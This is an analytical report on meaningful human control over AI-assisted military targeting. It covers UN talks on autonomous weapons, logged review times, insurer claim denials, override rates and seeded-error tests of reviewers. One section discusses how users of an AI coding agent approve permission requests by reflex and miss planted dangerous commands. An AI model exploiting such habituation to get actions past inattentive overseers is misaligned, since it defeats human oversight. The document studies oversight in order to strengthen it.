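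The phrase attracted support partly because it was vague. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, tried to make it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
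- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One can test for tracking by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. The army in the water tanker example wants to destroy launchers and spare farmers, but its reviewer approves the strike whether the vehicle under the trees is a launcher or a water tanker. The system has not responded to the reason that mattered most, so the approval fails the first condition.

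The reviewer whose name is on the approval is a poor candidate for meeting the second condition, having never learned how often the software confuses tankers with launchers and perhaps not knowing that it can. The officer who set up the queue might be a better candidate, if that officer knew that reviewers had no time to open the images. If nobody tested the software on tankers or thought about the queue, none of the people whose decisions led to the strike understood it.

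A one-second approval can still meet both conditions, for example if the officer has just seen the lorry firing and knows what the weapon will do.

A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. Strikes on men whom Lavender wrongly marked might trace back to the commanders who reportedly accepted its error rate, since they understood at least roughly what they had permitted. But a process that approved every man on the list did not respond to whether a particular man was a civilian. A ship's gun that reliably fires only at diving missiles may track its captain's reasons very well while the supervisor beside it contributes nothing. Meaningful control over a system therefore doesn't guarantee that each approval within it is meaningful.

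The philosophers' account is more useful for identifying where control has failed than for deciding how much control is enough. No system responds to every relevant fact. If the software and reviewer together recognised 95 tankers out of 100, a lawyer could not use the two conditions to decide whether that was sufficient.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. A group of government experts spent the last three of those years working on elements for a possible instrument. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

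The definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender and Maven would seem to fall outside it because they only recommend targets, while the Patriot's automatic mode would seem to fall within it. The chair later stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, which suggests that a force could not avoid the definition just by running such a weapon in another mode.

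He also explained that a particular formation counts as the attackers' choice if they identified it themselves, but a category such as "tanks", within which the system picks the individual objects, does not. The drones that launch at one formation and then hunt for scattered tanks could therefore switch in mid-flight from a target the attackers chose to targets the system chooses.

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should ensure a responsible chain of command, limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without a human, and be able to deactivate it in time. A separate clause said they should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but did not say how. Training could satisfy that clause, but so could an on-screen warning that every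 operator ignores.

At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates disagreed about how firm the clauses on bias should be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Ukraine asking for "must" in place of "should". Its delegate argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already makes mandatory. The change would bring the clause close to Article 57, since a reviewer who trusts the software too much is failing to verify. Peru supported the chair's proposals but wanted "to the extent feasible" instead of "as much as possible" in the first of the two paragraphs on bias.

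The experts adopted their report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had first weakened it by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability matters for approvals because, as the British delegate explained, it is the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. Some version of the automation-bias clause probably survived, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions and Armenia's delegate had welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised draft a day earlier.

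Even the word order was disputed. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both judgment and control. By the end, the chair and Türkiye used the phrase "control and human judgment", which could be read to allow control by something other than a person. Türkiye added that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

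Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, 76 states supported starting negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its membership. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed such negotiations, but the proposal failed. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

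The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations a month earlier, in a General Assembly committee. Both are right, but such a majority has little power in a body where a single objection can block a decision.

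### No minimum time and no minimum number of rejections

Decision support systems fall more clearly under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers military AI in general, not just weapons. The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but those states undertake to train the people who use military AI systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias.

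| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks of the human side |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | States that ratified it; the basic duty binds others as custom | Everything feasible to verify the target |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, for weapon systems | A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Nobody legally | Training to understand the system and reduce automation bias |
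| UN experts' elements of 2026 | Nobody so far | Control and human judgment sufficient to comply with the law |

None of these texts sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change). The UN draft of December 2025 came closest with its limits on duration, area and number of engagements, but it left each state to set the values.

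No single limit on a reviewer's workload would suit both an incoming missile and an apartment block, but a rule could require each force to set its own maximum number of nominations per reviewer per shift, justify it with tests and stop the queue when it is exceeded. None of the four texts requires this either.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission cannot pass legislation, and the hearing set no standard for review.

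### Binding rules, flexible standards and blame

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes the most detailed case for binding rules. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and to restrict other autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This restriction doesn't depend on anyone being alert in the last few seconds before an attack. It would rule out attacking a bus that carries troops, which is a lawful target while it does so but may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon finds it.

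Opponents reply that existing law already applies to these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia's position is weak on this point because a duty is difficult to enforce if each state decides what the duty requires. A better objection is that the proposed treaty concerns weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so an army could comply fully and still let reviewers approve each name on a list in 20 seconds.

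Defenders of a flexible standard can reply that a rule strict enough for a strike on a warehouse might keep a ship's crew from stopping an incoming missile in time. This is a strong argument against uniform rules, but it doesn't justify having no firm rules for slow decisions. The American standard would be more convincing if the Pentagon gave examples of approvals that don't meet it, such as one by a reviewer who had no access to the images.

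Some critics doubt that duties for the reviewer help at all. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems around them.

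A targeting cell could easily have a rule that reviewers must examine each nomination independently, while their superiors send them one a minute. After a mistaken strike, the log would show who clicked "approve". The UN draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines doesn't prevent the blame from falling on the reviewer, who is a person. The draft also says that states "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training, which places some of the burden on those above the reviewer but doesn't make these measures mandatory.

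The best reply is that removing the reviewer's duty would also remove a reason to refuse. Without a legal duty to verify the target, an officer who tells a superior that a minute is not enough has only a personal objection. Elish's concern is therefore a reason to extend the duty upwards, to whoever sets the number of nominations, the staffing and the deadline. Article 57 already allows this, since those people help to plan the attack. To apply it, an investigator would need to know what the reviewer could have done in the time available and who set that limit.

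## What review time shows about control

An investigator has to know how long a proper check takes before judging what a reviewer could have done in the time available. The investigator can set a lower limit by listing everything a reviewer must open and read before approving a target, and timing each item.

### A minimum time from the task

Suppose the file on the lorry under the trees contains six items that a reviewer should examine before approving a strike:

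- the current drone images
- older images of the same place
- the radio intercepts
- a map of protected sites
- the estimate of how many civilians are nearby
- the software's grounds for calling the lorry a rocket launcher

If each of the six items takes 25 seconds to check, the whole check takes at least 150 seconds. An operator who approves after 20 seconds has not had time to check even one.

It is safer to base the minimum review time on the fastest times at which skilled staff, working on easy files, can still answer a simple question about what they saw, because an average would be unfair to quick reviewers. If this reduces each item to 12 seconds, the minimum for six items falls to 72 seconds, and a reviewer who took 20 seconds can have read only one item properly. The minimum should also include loading time. In the earlier example, the images took five minutes to open, so anyone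 who approved a strike within five minutes of receiving it had not seen them.

A review time below the minimum can have innocent explanations. The reviewer may have read the file an hour earlier, or a colleague may have summarised part of it aloud. An investigator has to rule these out before concluding that nobody did the check.

A review shorter than the minimum proves that the reviewer did not do the check, but no length of time can prove that he or she did. Reviewers can leave a file open while they answer messages or fetch coffee, or spend ten minutes on the map without opening the images. Even someone who reads all six items carefully may have no authority to refuse.

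The minimum review time also depends on the decision. Approving the strike requires checking all six items, but a reviewer who sees a farmer filling a trough from the vehicle can reject it after the first, so 25 seconds may be enough for a sound rejection even though it is too short for a sound approval.

### Time over the whole chain

Final approval is often the shortest step, and a quick approval may be harmless if other people have already reviewed the target. Officer B.'s 20-second review in Gaza, for instance, doesn't show what an analyst had done before him. An investigator should therefore record how long each person spent at every stage and what they looked at.

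In this invented example, people spend exactly the same total time on two targets.

| Stage | Warehouse | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 40 minutes on images and intercepts | 20 seconds on the software's label |
| Targeting cell | 12 minutes, including a new image | 25 minutes on the analyst's summary |
| Legal adviser | 3 minutes on the cell's file | 15 minutes on the cell's file |
| Commander | 20 seconds on a one-page summary | 15 minutes on a one-page summary |
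| Total | 55 minutes 20 seconds | 55 minutes 20 seconds |

The commander spent only 20 seconds on the warehouse, but two people had already examined the evidence, and one of them had obtained a new image. Nobody looked at the images of the lorry. The lawyer and the commander may have thought hard about the weapon and the danger to bystanders, but they had to trust that the lorry had been identified correctly.

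A stage is an independent check of a target's identity only if the person at that stage looked at evidence other than the previous person's conclusion. By that standard, the warehouse had two checks and the lorry had none. The date of a check also matters, as the outdated file on the school in Minab showed.

### Patterns behind an average

For a single reviewer, how review times vary between cases is usually more informative than the average. Suppose two reviewers, Ines and Paul, each decide the same nine cases, which other staff have already graded by difficulty.

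| Difficulty | Ines (seconds) | Paul (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20, 25, 30 | 58, 60, 61 |
| Moderate | 55, 60, 70 | 59, 60, 62 |
| Hard | 150, 200, 240 | 57, 60, 63 |
| Median of all nine | 60 | 60 |

Ines and Paul have similar median review times, but Ines spends about eight times as long on hard cases as on easy ones, so something in the files is affecting how she works. Paul spends a minute on every case. He may be approving by routine, or following a checklist that takes a minute whatever the file contains. We can't tell which from the times alone, but they are a good reason for a supervisor to ask him what he saw in the hard cases. Nine cases are far too few for a firm judgment, and a real comparison would need hundreds.

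The people who grade each case's difficulty should not rely on the software's confidence score. Reviewers may slow down when the software is unsure and rush when it is confident, and grading by confidence score would make this look like attention to difficulty. Those reviewers would spend the least time on cases the software gets wrong with high confidence, such as the water tanker.

Approvals should normally take longer than rejections, because an approval requires reading the whole file and a rejection may need only one item. If approvals take 15 seconds and rejections four minutes, the reviewer probably approves by default and looks at the evidence only after becoming suspicious. Rejections may also take longer because they require a form, so the comparison should exclude the time spent writing.

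If review times fall as the queue grows, reviewers are probably speeding up because of the backlog. Suppose a reviewer spends 90 seconds on a case when five are waiting and 25 seconds when 60 are. The cases are unlikely to have become easier, unless the software sent a batch of duplicates. An investigator can rule this out by comparing only cases of the same difficulty. An investigator should also be careful when interpreting changes over a shift, because people may speed up in the first hour as they warm up and in the eighth because they have stopped reading.

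The average review time can stay the same even when reviewers spend much less time on each hard case. Suppose that on a quiet day, 80% of cases are easy and take 30 seconds each, while the other 20% are hard and take three minutes each. The average is one minute. If half the cases on a busy day are hard, and reviewers halve their time on each of these to 90 seconds while still spending 30 seconds on each easy case, the average is still one minute.

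### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Logged times have exposed very short approvals in American health insurance. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a process that the insurer Cigna used to review claims for tests and treatments. According to the report and Cigna's own description, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it considered each test or treatment acceptable.
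2. Software compared every claim with the list, and Cigna paid automatically if the diagnosis matched.
3. If it didn't match, the claim went to one of the company's doctors as a proposed denial.
4. The doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with others.

A doctor who agreed with the software was refusing to pay for a patient's care, so these denials correspond to a reviewer approving a strike.

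Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had received the care before the review. In a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025)), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information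 before they approved a denial.

The number of denials offers a second way to check review time, without relying on the 1.2-second figure. According to the scorecard, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If this doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, the average review took at most about 9.5 seconds. This assumes the scorecard counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it does. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

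The doctor's task determines whether 9.5 seconds could be enough. A doctor who knows the coverage policy by heart may compare a procedure with a diagnosis code in a few seconds. Nobody can read a patient's record in that time, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect doctors to examine it. The dispute is therefore partly about what the doctor's task was. Cigna's narrower description makes the short times more plausible, but it also means the doctor contributed less, because the software had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis.

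One patient's appeal shows that a longer review can fail too. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed the patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

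Tracking review time can expose rushed reviews, but it can also encourage them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who found wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that the company's nurses had already reviewed. In one case, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses told her to work faster. A scorecard that counted only speed would have rated her lower for the time she spent correcting the baby's file.

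The California lawsuit is still undecided. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that he allowed these claims in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and said it had used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

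By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The timetable that the two sides proposed in August gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the patients until 15 March to reply. A trial could establish how Cigna calculated the times and what its doctors could see on their screens.

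A quick review is easier to defend at an insurer than in a targeting cell, because a patient can appeal a denial and the people under a mistaken strike cannot. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, but the claims were mostly for a few hundred dollars.

### What experiments show about time and accuracy

Experiments suggest that extra time helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but that how they use that time matters more. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed people an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course and had them make their own. Participants had 10 to 25 seconds per case. With more time, they disagreed more often with the AI's wrong predictions.

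In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time for cases where the AI had low confidence, and told them why. This improved results when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. A targeting cell with limited staff could divide its time the same way, but that would leave the least time for catching mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulation, with correct software warnings, incorrect ones or none. The students could look up each drug in a reference, and the researchers measured the share of time they spent doing so. Students who spent a smaller share missed more prescribing errors and accepted more false warnings. The evidence was stronger for a simpler measure, whether a student had opened the relevant reference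 at all.

Students also looked things up less when they had the software's help. They chose how much to check, so the more careful students may already have been better prescribers. The result still suggests that investigators should ask which items a reviewer opened before asking how long the file was on the screen.

The effect of time pressure differs between people. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues gave participants logic puzzles and several kinds of AI help. People who tended to rely too much on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't, and time pressure changed which kinds of help were useful. Extra review time might therefore help some reviewers much more than others.

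None of these experiments used target files, so they can't show how many seconds a targeting cell needs. A force could find out by giving reviewers old files with different time limits. If the reviewers caught 20% of the mistakes in 20 seconds, 60% in two and a half minutes and 65% in ten minutes, most of the benefit would come in the first few minutes. After that, a newer image would probably help more than further study of the old one.

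### A mandatory minimum time

A force could make the task-based minimum mandatory by having the software block approval for the first 150 seconds. This would stop the fastest approvals, but a reviewer could spend the wait looking at a phone and miss the water tanker. In the search experiments, making people respond more slowly did little to improve their detection of rare items.

The rule could be useful even if every reviewer merely waited, because it would limit the number of approvals. If a cell keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock and they spend 70% of their time on reviews, that leaves 604,800 seconds a day, enough for 4,032 approvals at 150 seconds each. A commander who wanted 5,000 would have to add staff or accept fewer strikes. Reviewers would also have one less reason to skip the check, because skipping it would no longer let them approve more targets. But this works only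 if the clock runs for one file at a time. Otherwise, a reviewer could open 20 files together, wait 150 seconds and approve them all.

The minimum review time should apply only to approvals. If it also applied to rejections, a reviewer who found a clinic in the picture would have to wait two more minutes before rejecting the target.

However, the rule makes the time records less informative. A 20-second approval shows that nobody read the file, but under the rule the careless reviewer approves at 151 or 152 seconds, close to the time of a colleague who read quickly but properly. A force that wants to keep this evidence could send fast approvals to a second reviewer instead of blocking them. The first reviewer would have no timer to wait for, and the second would check the target before anyone attacked it.

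The most serious objection to a 150-second minimum is urgent defence. A gun that has six seconds to hit a missile can't wait 150 seconds for approval. The strike on the squad that was about to fire at Israeli soldiers took less than six minutes from detection to impact, and the minimum could have used up nearly half of that. The rule would need an exception for attacks in progress.

Such an exception invites abuse, since a cell under pressure can call almost anything urgent. The rule could require the officer who uses it to name the threat and the deadline for acting, which the officer could not do for a warehouse. A different unit could afterwards compare that statement with what happened.

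## What override rates show and how to test reviewers

Besides review times, a targeting cell's records show how often its reviewers overrode the machine. This override rate depends on how good the machine is as well as how good the reviewers are. An army could therefore be wrong to cite a rate of 10% as proof that its reviewers think for themselves, and a critic could be wrong to cite a rate of 0.1% as proof that they don't.

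### What makes up the rate

Reviewers override wrong recommendations, but also some correct ones, so the rate is a sum of two parts:

override rate = error share × detection rate + correct share × false rejection rate

The error share is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, and the correct share is the rest. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones they reject.

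Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files, catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct cases. Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects 9.5% of cases at random. The table shows the average results for 1,000 recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects, of 100 wrong recommendations | 50 | 9.5 |
| Rejects, of 900 correct recommendations | 45 | 85.5 |
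| Override rate | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Approves | 905 | 905 |
| Wrong share of what the reviewer approves | 5.5% | 10% |

Reviewer A nearly halved the machine's share of errors, while reviewer B left it unchanged. Anyone who saw only the override rates would think A and B were equally good.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 95 of the wrong ones and no correct ones has an override rate of 9.5%, and so does a reviewer who rejects 95 correct ones and no wrong ones. At this error share, an override rate of 9.5% is therefore compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 95%.

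Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose A's override rate falls from 9.5% to 5.9%. The software may have improved. If only 2% of its recommendations are now wrong and A works as before, the rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 5.9%. Or A may have become careless and now catch only 14% of the errors, which also gives 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 5.9%. A would approve 10 wrong recommendations per 1,000 in the first case and 86 in the second.

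### What a low rate can prove

A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught, although a high one proves little. Reviewers override every error they detect, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the share of recommendations that are wrong. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most one error in ten. In the earlier voice-check example, reviewers were exactly at this limit, because they removed 10 women from a list of 1,000 people that contained 100 errors.

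The extreme case is a reviewer who has never overridden a recommendation. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, each case has a 5% chance of ending in a justified override. The chance of no justified overrides in 200 cases is then 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. The chance of no overrides at all is even lower if the reviewer also rejects some correct recommendations. These figures depend heavily on the share of recommendations that are wrong.

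| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance of no override in 200 cases if the reviewer catches half the errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

A reviewer who approves everything unread has a 100% chance of no overrides in every row. In the last row, 200 cases barely distinguish this reviewer from one who catches half the errors. It would take about 6,000 cases without an override to give us reason to seriously doubt that the reviewer catches half the errors.

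An override rate of zero can mean that the machine makes very few errors or that reviewers aren't checking its nominations. An investigator can tell which only by knowing, from an independent source, what share of the nominations are wrong. The investigator should first check whether reviewers stopped any nominations without a recorded override. A reviewer with doubts may phone the analyst and ask them to withdraw the nomination, or may let it expire, and either action might not be recorded as an override.

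People who haven't seen the machine's output could estimate what share of its recommendations are wrong by thoroughly checking a random sample of them. The Israeli army reportedly did something similar with Lavender and found an error rate of 10%. At that rate, reviewers who caught half the errors would have rejected about 1,850 of the 37,000 people on the list.

### Published rates

The Israeli military gave no override rate in its statements on Lavender, and neither did Hegseth or Cooper in their assurances about Maven. Kochavi said the army attacked half of the targets it produced during the 2021 war, but this does not mean that reviewers rejected the other half, because an army can leave an approved target alone for many reasons, such as a lack of aircraft.

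Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives civilian approval rates for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Anthropic says the 97% suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but adds that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, perfectly careful users would also approve 97%. The figure for plans shows that users will object to some of what Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is wrong.

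An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. The override rate has thus fallen from 7% to 3%, which could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent has improved, or that it asks about different actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents, and reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Here too, the rise in approval by itself could come from better code.

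Surveys give some direct evidence of careless approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Only 47.7% of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) believed they read permission requests carefully. People may misjudge their own care, though, and neither figure measures how many dangerous requests they approved.

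### Seeded errors

Testers can measure the detection rate directly by putting seeded errors (recommendations known to be wrong) into the queue. They don't need to know the machine's error share for this.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid software testers. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of nominal approval than the 97%. But Anthropic was promoting an automatic check as a replacement for these requests. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

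Using more seeded errors makes the estimated detection rate more precise. If a cell catches 45 of 60 seeded errors, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. With 15 of 20, the interval would be 53% to 89%, and with 180 of 240, it would be 69% to 80%. Quadrupling the number of seeded errors roughly halves the width of the interval.

Getting the same information from natural errors would take much longer. If 1% of nominations are wrong, experts would have to check about 6,000 of them thoroughly to find 60 errors.

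The tester must also include files known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. These files give the false rejection rate. The tester can then rearrange the override formula to estimate the machine's error share:

error share = (override rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false rejection rate)

For reviewer A, this gives (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (50% − 5%) = 10%, which is correct. For reviewer B, the numerator and denominator are both zero, because random rejections contain no information about the machine. The formula works only if the override rate excludes the test files and the seeded errors are about as hard to catch as real ones.

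### Twenty years of fake bombs

Airports have used seeded errors for decades, under the name threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works at a European airport:

1. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item to the image of a passenger's bag. It did this to 2.9% of bags, and other airports use 1% to 4%.
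2. The screener (the officer who examines the image) presses a button on suspecting a banned item.
3. The system immediately reveals whether the item was fake.
4. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

The system records each fake item as caught or missed. European rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

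Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a lucky one. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only when the images were hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90%.

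Decisions about a person's job call for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The reliability for k times as many images follows from a standard formula, which fitted the airport's data:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. A reviewer in a targeting cell who handles 90 files a day, 3% of them seeded, would need 37 working days to see 100 seeds and more than 140 to see 390. Ten such reviewers together would see 60 seeds in just over two days. A force can therefore quickly learn how well a cell performs, but it should be slow to judge any one reviewer.

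The scores also predicted how well screeners did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real banned items through the checkpoint. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another.

Seeded images can also show how working conditions affect detection. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the same screeners' results at a noisy checkpoint and in a quiet room elsewhere. In the quiet room, they caught more fake items and took longer. In both places, they caught fewer as a session went on, especially when they had many bags to check. These effects were small compared with the differences between individuals. The airport's system didn't provide false alarm rates, so screeners may have caught more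 in the quiet room partly because they were readier to call any bag suspicious.

### Whether the seeds resemble real errors

Planted test items that are too easy to spot make reviewers look better than they are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 images from their airport. The screeners found 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The airport's screeners had caught 88% of the fake items, which probably overstates how many real ones they would catch.

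Airport security did far worse in undercover tests in the United States, where investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The investigators had no special training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. These tests took place in a different country and covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray image, so unrealistic images can explain at most part of the difference. Still, a score on seeded images can't be taken as the chance of stopping a real attacker.

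In one respect, reviewers are easier to test in a targeting cell than screeners are at a checkpoint. Screeners can see the actual bag, so the system has to add the fake item to an image of it. Reviewers of target files usually can't see the target, so testers can prepare an entire test file and have experts check it beforehand. Past mistakes would be the best source, such as the file on a military building that had since become a school, with the place names changed.

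The mix of errors in a test matters as much as the realism of each file. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors that are visible in the image, such as a clinic next door, but only 20% of mistaken identities. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 55%. If nine in ten real errors are mistaken identities, the true rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. A test of the voice check on Lavender's targets would have shown almost perfect detection if the only errors planted in it were women.

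Seeding errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. A cell with 1% natural errors that adds 3% seeded ones roughly quadruples the frequency of errors. The detection rate measured with seeds in the queue could fall if the testing stopped.

### Who should run the tests

Reviewers may know that tests take place, but they shouldn't know which files are tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, shows how hard it is to keep tests secret when colleagues test each other. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, which suggests that the local staff's results had been too good. At seven of the ten airports that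 GAO contacted, officials said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

Zenko concludes that such tests should be independent and unannounced. The officer in charge of a targeting cell wants a good score, so an inspector outside the chain of command should write the seeded files and choose when to insert them. The inspector also needs some authority over how the cell responds to the results. According to GAO, TSA headquarters did not require airports to follow the recommendations from TSA's covert tests or check whether they had.

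### Keeping test targets out of real strikes

A screener who misses a fake bomb lets through an ordinary bag, but a reviewer who misses a seeded error has approved an attack. If the file contains the coordinates of a real farm, a fault in the software could send an aircraft there. The following safeguards would reduce that risk:

1. The seeded file shows the reviewer a plausible position, but the record behind it contains no coordinates that a weapon could use. In Anthropic's test, likewise, only the text on the screen was dangerous.
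2. The system passes on an approval only if the target is on a separate list of genuine nominations. A filter that merely removed known test files would let one through if somebody forgot to register it.
3. The system tells the reviewer about the test as soon as he or she has decided. Otherwise, the reviewer might mention the target to a colleague or phone a drone crew to take a look.
4. Two people outside the cell compare all test files with the outgoing orders at the end of each shift, and can stop the orders if a file is missing.
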